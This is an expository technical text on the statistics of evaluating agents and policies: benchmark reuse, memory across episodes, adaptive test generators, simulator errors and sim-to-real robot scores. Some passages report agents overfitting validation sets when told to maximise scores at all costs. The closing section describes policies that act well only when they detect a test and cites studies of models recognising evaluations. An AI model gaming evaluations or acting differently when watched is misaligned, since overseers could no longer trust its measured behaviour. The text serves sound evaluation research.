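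### Language-model agents and reused benchmarks

Language model agents can now do the redesigning. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based agents eight machine learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An agent repeatedly edited the training code, trained a model and asked for the model's score on a validation set that the agent could not see. The researchers kept a further holdout set for their own use.

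After up to several hundred rounds, validation and holdout scores remained close on all eight tasks. The researchers then replaced the scores shown to the agents with a single bit indicating whether a model had improved on the best so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on the holdout data.

One-bit feedback also makes the overfitting easy to bound. With 50 queries and 5,000 validation examples, the first model's accuracy has a margin of 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible records of when the improvements occurred, but the margin is only 4.7 points. A sharper inequality gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, where the measured gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

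Bertran and colleagues attribute the small gaps to how little information a successful strategy contains. They had a language model summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent then tried to reproduce the result using this summary and the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, it came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it.

The outcome was different when agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, but all but 6 of the other 64. The experiment changed the agents' access and instructions together, and for some tasks also used smaller validation sets or incorrect labels, so it doesn't show how much each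 change contributed.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows why good experience with reusing single-score benchmarks may not carry over to benchmarks with several scores. Suppose three models, submitted in turn, have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. If both tasks count equally, the third model is no improvement on the second, but it is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second task. With many possible weightings, many more submissions can be the best so far under at least one of them, and each one that is gives the developer new information.

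For a fixed number of tasks and a fixed accuracy, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is of order log k, the required size grows as √k, as it does for general adaptive queries.

Allouah and Duchi tested this with a majority-vote attack on data from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent each question to one of two language models at random. With multi-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. With single-score feedback, she saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The gap in the table is the 90th percentile, over repeated attacks, of the largest difference between the best score on the reused data and on held-out data. A false winner is an attacker who ranks first on the reused data but not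 on the held-out data.

| Benchmark | Gap in percentage points, multi-task | Gap, single score | False winners, multi-task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

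A developer can also overfit without seeing any scores if the test questions are in the training data, as with the two-door lookup table. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates this by training "cheating" versions of two small, older language models, BART and T5, on public test questions. One version of BART beat the best listed model on nine of ten tasks in HELM Lite. Its accuracy on legal questions was 99.9%, versus 75.7% for the best listed model.

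*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in publicly released base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Limiting feedback doesn't help against such leaks. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds would fail if the agent's language model had memorised the validation data.

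### Held-out episodes for a few finalists

With a simulator, the evaluator can draw new scenarios for each policy, which takes no more simulator calls than reusing a shared set. For 10,000 adaptively chosen policies, 2,580 new scenarios per policy are enough to estimate all of them within 0.05 with 95% probability. But new episodes may be expensive if they come from recorded data or hand-built levels, or if people must grade the results.

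Testing a few finalists on held-out episodes after training and redesign end is often enough. The finite-class bound then needs to cover only those finalists. For ten finalists, with returns between 0 and 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 1,200 held-out episodes. If the winner scores 0.83, its true value is between 0.78 and 0.88, and it is at most 0.10 worse than the best finalist. The finalists can be networks of any size, trained in any way on other episodes, because the bound depends only on how many there are.

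The evaluator must freeze the finalist policies before anyone sees the held-out episodes. If the game has recognisable levels, she needs 1,200 new levels, because new attempts at the training levels would again reward policies for memorising them.

Suppose the team then designs ten more finalists and tests them on the same 1,200 episodes. If they learned only which of the first ten won, there are ten possible second groups, so the bound has to cover 110 policies and requires about 1,680 episodes. If they saw all ten scores to the nearest percentage point, it requires about 10,400. If they instead draw a new batch for the second round, they need about 1,340 episodes per round, or 2,680 in total, for the same overall failure probability of 0.05.

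Held-out episodes may still not settle the order of finalists with similar scores. In the photograph competition, Blum and Hardt compared the leading submission with the next nine on 8,400 held-out photographs. They used a paired test, which benefits from the correlation between similar submissions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

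## What if the evaluated system learns during or between episodes?

Uniform convergence theorems cover a system that learns within an episode. They don't apply directly if the system carries what it has learned into the next episode, because its returns then depend on one another. A finite VC dimension is also not enough to guarantee uniform convergence when a test generator picks each new episode based on earlier results. This is the reverse of designers adapting their policies to a fixed set of episodes.

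### Learning within an episode

Since a policy can depend on everything the agent has observed during the episode, a rule for learning from experience is itself a policy.

A two-armed bandit is a simple example. At each step, an agent chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the simulator starts it by drawing each arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1. These two probabilities are the hidden state. Each policy in the class tries each arm N times, then commits to the one that gave more rewards of 1 (or to the first arm if they tie). N can be any whole number from 0 to 50, so there are 51 policies.

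The arm that the agent commits to pays with an average probability of 2/3 − 1/(6(N + 1)). More trials improve the choice but leave fewer steps in which to profit from it:

| N | Steps spent on trials | Chosen arm's average probability | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.583 | 0.582 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.643 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.659 | 0.595 |
| 50 | 100 | no steps left | 0.500 |

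The finite-class bound requires about 1,520 episodes to estimate all 51 values within 0.05 with 95% probability. Each episode needs a new pair of arms. If the evaluator reused one pair throughout, the estimates would apply only to that pair, and N = 0 would look best whenever the first arm was better.

The bound depends on the number of learning rules, not on how much each rule can learn. A program that trains a million-parameter network from scratch in every episode, always with the same settings, is a single policy, and 740 episodes are enough to evaluate it. The trained weights are a function of the episode's history, so they don't enlarge the class of policies, although the class does grow if the evaluator wants to choose among different starting weights.

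For an infinite class, remembering more of the history can raise the VC dimension. The class of pricing rules that weigh four observed quantities has VC dimension 5. If the rules can also separately weigh the same quantities from each of the previous nine days, the dimension rises to 41, and Theorem 3.2 of Kearns and colleagues requires roughly eight times as many trees.

### Memory that lasts from one episode to the next

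The proofs for trees and scenarios assume a fixed policy. An agent that updates its memory or weights after each episode changes its policy based on earlier results. Its returns can therefore depend on one another even if the evaluator draws every scenario independently.

Suppose an agent's probability of success rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over a test of 1,000 episodes. The observed success rate will be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.015. This is a precise estimate of the average over the test, but the agent's probability of success in the next episode is about 0.8. An agent that deteriorated steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 would get about the same score.

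A martingale bound states what such a test does establish. Let X_t be the return of episode t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let μ_t be its expected value given everything that happened in earlier episodes. The difference X_t − μ_t then has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

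P(|average of X_t − average of μ_t| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for independent episodes, so 740 episodes are again enough for ε = δ = 0.05. The union bound still works, so 2,120 episodes are enough for 1,000 learning agents. But the guarantee is now for the average of the μ_t. *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2013) studies this quantity and distinguishes it from the single expected value that an average usually estimates.

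If the evaluator saves a copy of the agent before each episode and draws the scenarios independently, μ_t is the value of the t-th copy. The average of the μ_t is then the expected value of a copy picked at random, and it is within 0.05 of the observed average. If memory could never make the agent worse, the observed average minus 0.05 would also be a lower bound on the agent's success in the next episode.

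Averaging only the recent episodes reduces the lag but increases the noise. In the improving-agent example, the last 300 episodes have an average success probability of 0.71, with a margin of 0.078. The last 100 average 0.77, which is closer to the current 0.8, but the margin grows to 0.136. Predicting the next episode from either window requires an assumption about how fast the agent changes.

### Resets and independent lifetimes

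A long test of one agent may also not represent other copies of it. Suppose the agent stores a lesson after its first episode, and the lesson has a 50% chance of being correct. With a correct lesson it succeeds in 80% of later episodes, and with a wrong one in 20%. A test of 1,000 episodes will give a score near 0.8 or near 0.2. Either score is accurate for the agent that was tested, and the martingale bound holds in both cases. But a company that installs copies of the agent at many sites will get an average success rate of about 0.5, which a single test can't measure.

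The evaluator can avoid this by treating the agent's whole lifetime, from empty memory to the last episode, as one long episode. The agent's memory is then part of that episode's history, and the learning rule is again a fixed policy. The earlier bounds apply, with m as the number of independent lifetimes. In the stored-lesson example with ten lifetimes, the overall average has a standard deviation of about 0.095, and lengthening each lifetime barely reduces it.

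Another remedy is to reset the agent before every test episode, either to an empty memory or to a saved copy. The reset has to include everything the agent can read later, such as files it has written, and a saved copy must not have seen the test scenarios. The designs answer different questions, as the agent that improves from 0.2 to 0.8 shows:

| Test design | What the result describes | Result | Needed for an error of 0.05 |
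|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to empty memory | a new agent's first episode | 0.2 | 740 episodes |
| Reset to the final saved copy | that copy, if it stops learning | 0.8 | 740 episodes after training |
| One continuous run | the average over that run | 0.5 | 740 episodes |
| Independent lifetimes | the learning rule, averaged over a lifetime | 0.5 | 740 lifetimes |

Independent lifetimes require the most simulation. At 1,000 episodes each, 740 lifetimes take 740,000 episodes. They also provide more information, because the evaluator can average performance across lifetimes at each episode number to get a learning curve. By the union bound, 2,120 lifetimes are enough to estimate all 1,000 points on this curve to within 0.05.

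For infinite classes, lifetimes require even more samples because the bound in Theorem 3.2 grows with the horizon. A lifetime of 1,000 ten-step episodes has 10,000 steps, so the bound is about 1,000 times as large as for a single episode. Building complete trees of that depth is impossible, but scenarios still work.

### Language-model agents with persistent memory

Benchmarks for language-model agents have mostly reset the agent between tasks. *MemoryArena* (2026) observes that they typically consist of independent tasks, each completed in one session. *SEA-Eval* (2026) notes that current agents start afresh at every task, and compares them to patients with amnesia, who keep their skills but can't store new experiences. Separate tasks make independent results easier to obtain, but these benchmarks measure only how an agent performs when it starts with an empty memory.

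*MemoryArena* instead links its subtasks, so that later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the theory's terms, each whole chain of sessions is one episode, and m is the number of independent chains. Counting each session as an episode would make the results look more precise than they are.

*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) addresses how averages can hide change. It studies language models whose weights stay fixed while an external text memory grows over a stream of tasks. Its framework, SeqMem-Eval, tracks both the model's final performance and how memory updates affect its predictions along the stream.

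*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tests saved copies of agents that go through ten rounds of memory updates with fixed model weights. Only training episodes can change an agent's memory. The researchers measure success on the same held-out tasks throughout, so a change in score can't come from a change in the tasks. The benchmarks are ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The researchers find that accumulating memory can harm an agent, and they link this to agents reproducing earlier errors.

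The experiment uses three random seeds. If each seed counts as one independent lifetime, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results can show that memory sometimes does harm, but estimating how often across lifetimes would take many more seeds or further assumptions.

*EvoMemBench* (2026) compares 15 memory methods and distinguishes memory within an episode from memory across episodes. No form of memory worked consistently in all settings, and giving the model a long record of past text remained highly competitive. Memory of how to carry out tasks was more effective when the stored experience matched the structure of the new task. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent's success rate only rises with experience, or treat its average over a test as a safe lower bound on later performance.

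### Episodes chosen in response to the system

An adaptive test generator uses earlier results to find episodes more informative or more likely to cause a failure. For one policy that doesn't learn, the martingale bound still applies, with μ_t as the policy's expected return on the episode the generator is about to draw. The union bound extends this to a finite class. But for an infinite class, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough to guarantee uniform convergence.

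Suppose each episode has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and each policy succeeds exactly when the difficulty is at most its cut-off θ. This class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. Grading an episode takes a lot of resources, so the evaluator tosses a coin for each one and grades about half of them. If the generator had fixed all the difficulties in advance, a large enough graded half would give an accurate success rate for every θ at once.

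But suppose the generator learns whether the evaluator graded each episode. It makes the next one harder if she did and easier if she didn't, always halving the remaining range:

| Episode | Difficulty | Graded? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | yes | 0.500 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | no | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.625 | yes | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.688 | yes | 0.688 to 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.719 | no | 0.688 to 0.719 |

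Every graded episode is now easier than every ungraded one. The policy with cut-off 0.70 succeeds in all three graded episodes and fails in both ungraded ones. However long this binary search continues, some policy scores 100% on the graded episodes but succeeds in only about half of all episodes.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of sampling as a game against an adversary, who needn't be malicious. The paper gives the example of a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users and then sends them down less congested roads, which changes the traffic it is measuring.

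Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, give an example that doesn't involve leaving episodes ungraded. In terms of difficulties, the generator tosses a coin to choose between an easier and a harder episode. After an easier one, it takes the next pair from between the two difficulties, and after a harder one, from above both. Some cut-off then succeeds in every episode, although its probability of success, averaged over the tosses, was only about 3/4. (Rakhlin and Sridharan put the expected gap at 1/2, but their definition gives 1/4. Either way, it doesn't shrink as the test gets longer.)

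### From VC dimension to Littlestone dimension

The VC proof counts how many ways a class can label a fixed list of inputs. In an adaptive test, the next episode depends on earlier coin tosses, so there are up to 2^t possibilities for the episode after t tosses. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason the usual argument fails.

A test of m episodes becomes a tree with 2^m − 1 possible episodes. For trajectory trees, the exponential number of nodes added only a factor of H to the bound, but here the tree's depth is m, the number of episodes. Sauer's lemma then allows roughly 2^(md) labellings for a class of VC dimension d. This grows faster than exp(−2mε²) shrinks, so the product of the two no longer goes to zero as m increases.

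The Littlestone dimension uses such trees to measure the complexity of a class of functions. Each node of a complete binary tree holds an input, and the input's label determines which branch comes next. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some function in the class gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. If all nodes at the same depth must hold the same input, this definition reduces to the VC dimension, so the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension.

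With seven levels of difficulty, thresholds shatter a tree of depth 3. The root is level 4, the next nodes are levels 2 and 6, and the last are levels 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the eight possible cut-offs produces a different one of the eight paths. Doubling the number of levels adds about one to the depth, so thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension.

Alon and colleagues prove that a random sample can represent an adaptively chosen stream for every function in a class if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. For dimension d, the number of sampled items that suffices is of order

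(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

regardless of the length of the stream. The evaluator can reach this with ordinary random sampling, such as grading each episode with a fixed probability. Rakhlin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for martingales, where the evaluator compares average returns with the average of their conditional expectations. Littlestone dimension again decides the question for two-valued functions, and a version of fat-shattering dimension on trees decides it for real-valued ones.

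In place of the list of labellings, both proofs use rules that label each input based on the inputs or outcomes so far. For every function in the class and every path through the tree, one of these rules must match the function along that path, but different rules can match it on different paths. Suppose each node on the bottom level has its own function, which is 1 at that node and 0 everywhere else. The functions label the whole tree in as many ways as there are bottom nodes, but two rules are enough. One labels every node 0, and the other labels the bottom nodes 1 and all other nodes 0. In general, a class of Littlestone dimension d needs at most C(m,0) + … + C(m,d) rules on a tree of depth m, the same expression as in Sauer's lemma. A martingale inequality for each rule and a union bound over the rules then complete the simplest version of the proof.

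On a computer, binary search must end because numbers have finite precision. If each policy's cut-off is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^32 policies and the Littlestone dimension is at most 32. When every episode is graded, the martingale inequality and the union bound show that about 5,200 episodes are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

### Generators that can't aim too precisely

The binary search also fails if the generator has to choose episodes randomly enough. In a smoothed model, the generator can still react to everything that has happened, but it chooses a probability distribution for each episode instead of the episode itself. No outcome may be more than 1/σ times as likely under this distribution as under some base distribution. If the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01, the generator must spread its choice over at least 1% of that range.

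For thresholds, rounding each cut-off to a grid of 10,001 values spaced 0.0001 apart then gives a bound. An episode falls between two neighbouring grid values with probability at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, whatever the generator does, so rounding changes a policy's expected success rate by at most 0.01. Any policy's observed success rate lies between those of its neighbours on the grid, so if all the grid estimates are within 0.04 of their conditional averages, every policy's estimate is within 0.05 of its own. This takes about 4,030 episodes, even if cut-offs have unlimited precision.

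Other classes of finite VC dimension may have no finite grid that brackets every policy in this way. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) handles them by comparing the adaptive episodes with a larger set of independent ones. For each episode, we could draw many points from the uniform distribution and accept each with a probability proportional to the generator's density there. The first accepted point has exactly the generator's chosen distribution. With σ = 0.01, drawing about 990 points per episode gives a 95% chance that all of 1,000 episodes have an accepted point. The adaptive test is then contained in a set of 990,000 independent points, which thresholds can label in only 990,001 ways.

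The paper's main theorem bounds regret in online learning, where a learner makes a prediction in each round and then sees the answer. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T rounds, with VC dimension d, the bound's leading term is of order √(T·d·ln(1/σ)), ignoring other logarithmic factors. The comparison with independent points can be used to bound both regret and evaluation error, though a regret bound is not itself a bound on evaluation error.

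The dependence on σ matters for generators that search for rare failures. To concentrate on a set of scenarios with probability one in a million, a generator needs σ to be about one in a million. This makes ln(1/σ) three times as large as it is at σ = 0.01, so reaching a given average regret takes only three times as many rounds.

That calculation assumes that the learner knows the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) gives a method that works without this knowledge, with regret of order √(dT/σ), again ignoring logarithms. The same change in σ then multiplies the number of rounds needed by 10,000. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives a more computationally practical method for this setting, but its regret is larger than the optimal rate by a factor of √d.

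*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) describes the results with and without a known base distribution as essentially the same. This is true of whether learning is possible, but not of how difficult it is when σ is small. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) also proves that the two settings differ in difficulty when the learner predicts probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss. An evaluator who wrote the test generator has an advantage because she can use the simulator's ordinary distribution of scenarios as the base and limit how far the generator departs from it.

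An accurate average over adaptively chosen episodes still measures performance only on the mixture that the generator produced. If difficult cases were overrepresented in that mixture, a policy that succeeded in 60% of test episodes might succeed in 95% of ordinary ones. The evaluator can also estimate the ordinary rate by freezing the policy and running it on a separate batch of 740 independent scenarios.

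## What if the real environment differs from the simulator or reacts to the policy?

All the guarantees so far concern a policy's value in the simulator. Its real value can differ from the estimate for two reasons, which a simple identity separates:

V_real(π) − V̂(π) = [V_real(π) − V_sim(π)] + [V_sim(π) − V̂(π)].

The last bracket is sampling error. Uniform convergence keeps it within ε for every policy in the class, and more episodes reduce it. The other bracket is the model gap, the difference between the policy's values in the real environment and in the simulator, and more episodes do not change it.

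If the model gap is at most G for every policy, each estimate is within ε + G of the real value. The argument that gave a bound of 2ε on how much worse the selected policy can be than the best in the class now gives 2ε + 2G. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves the 2G part for the policy that is optimal in the simulator. With ε = 0.05 and G = 0.1, the selected policy could be up to 0.30 worse. For 1,000 policies, ten million episodes would make ε negligible, but the selected policy could still be 0.20 worse.

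The gap between simulated and real values harms selection only if it varies between policies. If a simulator overestimates every policy's value by exactly 0.1, it still ranks the policies correctly.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the model gap by adding up single-step errors, measured in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the probability of a promotion is 0.30 in the simulator and 0.31 in reality, the distance is 0.01.

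Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within α of the real one. The start state and the rewards are the same in both environments, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Now imagine running one policy in both environments side by side. As long as the two runs are in the same state, the policy takes the same action in both, and we can pair the random outcomes so that the next states agree with probability at least 1 − α. After t transitions, the probability that the runs have separated is therefore at most tα, and the expected rewards at that point differ by at most tα. The first reward comes before any transition, so over H steps the total difference is at most

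0 + α + 2α + … + (H − 1)α = αH(H − 1)/2.

For α = 0.01 and H = 10, the bound is 0.45, while returns can be as high as 10. If the simulator's rewards can also be wrong by up to η per step, the bound grows by ηH. For policies that use memory, α has to cover the next observation as well as the next state, so that runs that agree also share the same history.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon, while the largest possible return grows only in proportion to it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts too much, because runs that have already separated can't separate again. The runs still agree after t transitions with probability at least (1 − α)^t, which gives the smaller bound

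H − (1 − (1 − α)^H)/α.

For α = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows:

| Horizon = largest return | Usual bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 448.5 | 204.9 |

The tighter bound can't be improved without more assumptions. For example, if a machine earns 1 every day and never breaks down in the simulator, but the real machine breaks down permanently with probability α each day, the gap equals the tighter bound exactly. To keep the gap within 5% of the largest return over 100 steps, α can be at most about 0.001.

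### Why optimisation finds the simulator's errors

The lemma requires α to hold in every state that a policy in the class can reach. For a single policy, errors in states it never reaches don't matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. But another policy may spend most of its time in states that the first never enters, and the data used to build a simulator usually come from only a few policies.

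For example, a shop owner has only ever offered discounts on single days. She fits a simulator to her records, and it predicts takings of 0.4 on every discount day and 0.3 on every full-price day. This matches all her data. In reality, customers stock up during a discount, so if it continues, each further day brings in only 0.1. Over ten days, the simulator gives the following returns:

| Policy | Simulated return | Real return |
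|---|---|---|
| Always full price | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Discount every second day | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always discount | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The simulator is exactly right about two of the three policies, but an optimiser will choose the third, which is the worst in reality.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation. They note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest model gap over the policy class (G above) rather than the average prediction error.

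The policy with the largest gap is hard to find directly, so they treat the search as a separate reinforcement learning problem. The reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error there, and the policy that collects the most reward shows where to gather more real data. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the policies' values. The criterion also ignores errors that don't affect the policies' values. For example, a simulator that leaves out the static on a background television predicts camera images badly but still gives every policy the right value.

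Choosing the best of many policies in simulation can exploit the simulator's errors even without a clever optimiser. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a real success rate of 0.5, and the simulator's errors vary between policies with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the highest simulated success rate will be about 0.66. This overestimate matches the one in the first example of selection by luck, where each policy ran on 100 episodes. More episodes would have removed the overestimate in that example, but here they would only measure the simulator's errors more precisely.

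### Simulated and real scores of robot policies

Nobody can measure α at every state a robot might reach, so researchers run several policies both in simulation and on real robots and compare the scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, reflects how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by finding, for each policy, the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averaging these differences over all policies. The average is zero if the ranking is perfect.

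Some of the newest simulators are learned world models, neural networks that predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. Nobody has to program the physics. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings of real robot arms. They started simulated runs of eight policies from the opening images of real trials, and a vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 runs, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard.

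Conventional simulators did less well in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instructions, and the objects. SIMPLER, one of the three simulators, didn't support varying the objects.

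| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after briefly training the policies on its data | 0.875 | 0.015 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was uncorrelated with the real one when the appearance changed. REALM had the higher average, yet both simulators put the policy that did best in reality first in three of the four comparisons. The brief training helped, since without it a policy may fail in a simulator merely because the images look unfamiliar. According to the study, too much training makes the policies fit fixed movements and makes it hard to tell how well they generalise.

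The comparison also covers only five policies, and a random ordering of five has a 12% chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more. The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had five real runs on each of nine tasks for each type of change, and with 45 runs Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.20.

Other checks have been even smaller. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting positions for each of four tasks and found strong correlations but also a bias in the scores. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared three policies on one task in simulation and reality. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both.

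Even a correlation near 1 doesn't bound the model gap for a whole class. The correlation is still 1 if the simulator adds 0.3 to every score, and it describes only the policies in the sample. Jeon and colleagues tested eight existing policies, and a policy trained to score well in their world model might exploit errors that didn't arise with those eight. One error they mention is that objects can disappear from the generated video. They instruct the scoring model to look for such errors and give credit for progress made before them.

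The simulation lemma helps little here because the 30-second runs, at 15 images per second, have about 450 steps, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 5% would require an α of about 0.0002 per image. Scores can agree with a larger α when the image errors don't change what the robot does, but one has to check that by experiment.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

A small number of real runs can correct the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy averages 0.80 over 1,000 simulated environments. The evaluator then tests it in 60 other environments, each set up both in reality and in simulation, and it averages 0.63 in reality and 0.78 in simulation. The simulated average was 0.15 too high on these 60, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

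*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for such estimates using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, if the paired environments and the additional simulated ones come from the same distribution. The simulator's quality affects only the width of the interval. More simulation can't narrow the interval below the uncertainty about the correction, which depends on the number of pairs.

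The method saves real runs only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. When the two kinds of score have equal variance, the formula for common random numbers shows that their correlation must exceed 1/2. The researchers tested this with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs per estimate:

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real runs saved |
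|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

In the first case, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. The third case is the same as the second except that it leaves out the hardest starting position. The simulator captured the difference between that position and the others, but not the smaller differences among the others. The guarantee is also only approximate in these experiments, because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the paired ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method to fine manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

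The correction applies to only one policy, so this method doesn't give a uniform guarantee for a large class. Ten finalists need ten sets of real runs, and each finalist's correction gets a tenth of the allowed failure probability. As with held-out episodes, the evaluator has to freeze the finalists before making those runs.

### Policies that can tell a test from real use

A model gap can arise even if the simulator is accurate in every respect that matters for the task. Suppose every simulated episode contains a harmless detail that never occurs in reality, such as a certain background colour. Suppose also that a policy follows rule A, which always succeeds, when it detects this detail, and otherwise follows rule B, which always fails. The policy's simulated value is 1 and its real value is 0.

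No number of simulated episodes can reveal this. In the simulator, the two-branch policy and a policy that follows rule A everywhere produce data with exactly the same distribution, so any confidence interval computed from the data also has the same distribution for both. If the interval covers the real value with 95% probability for each policy, it must contain both 0 and 1 with at least 90% probability, and an interval that contains both does not narrow down the real value. An evaluator with access to the policy's code may find the second branch by reading it.

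Uniform convergence still holds in this example, because 1 is the policy's correct value in the simulator. But the α in the simulation lemma is no longer small, because the distributions of observations in the two environments don't overlap. The same failure occurs when a policy infers the simulator's random seed, and from it the random numbers that the policy should not see.

When the differences are less obvious, their size limits the model gap. Let β be the total variation distance between the distributions of a policy's complete episodes in the simulator and in reality. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the model gap is at most β. Given one episode that is equally likely to come from either environment, the best possible observer identifies its source with probability (1 + β)/2. If that observer is right at most 55% of the time, the gap is at most 0.10. A weak observer's failure to tell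 the episodes apart does not bound the gap, because a better observer might succeed.

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. The models' AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score for looking like a test than a random transcript from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The highest figure implies a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals inside six models that separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

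These results don't show that models behave differently when tested. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked directly, not whether they suspect one unprompted or act on the suspicion. Their test and non-test transcripts came from public sources and also differed in other ways. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the test environment. A strange request that makes a model suspect a test will do the same in real use, so the test still represents real use if the mix of tasks is the same.

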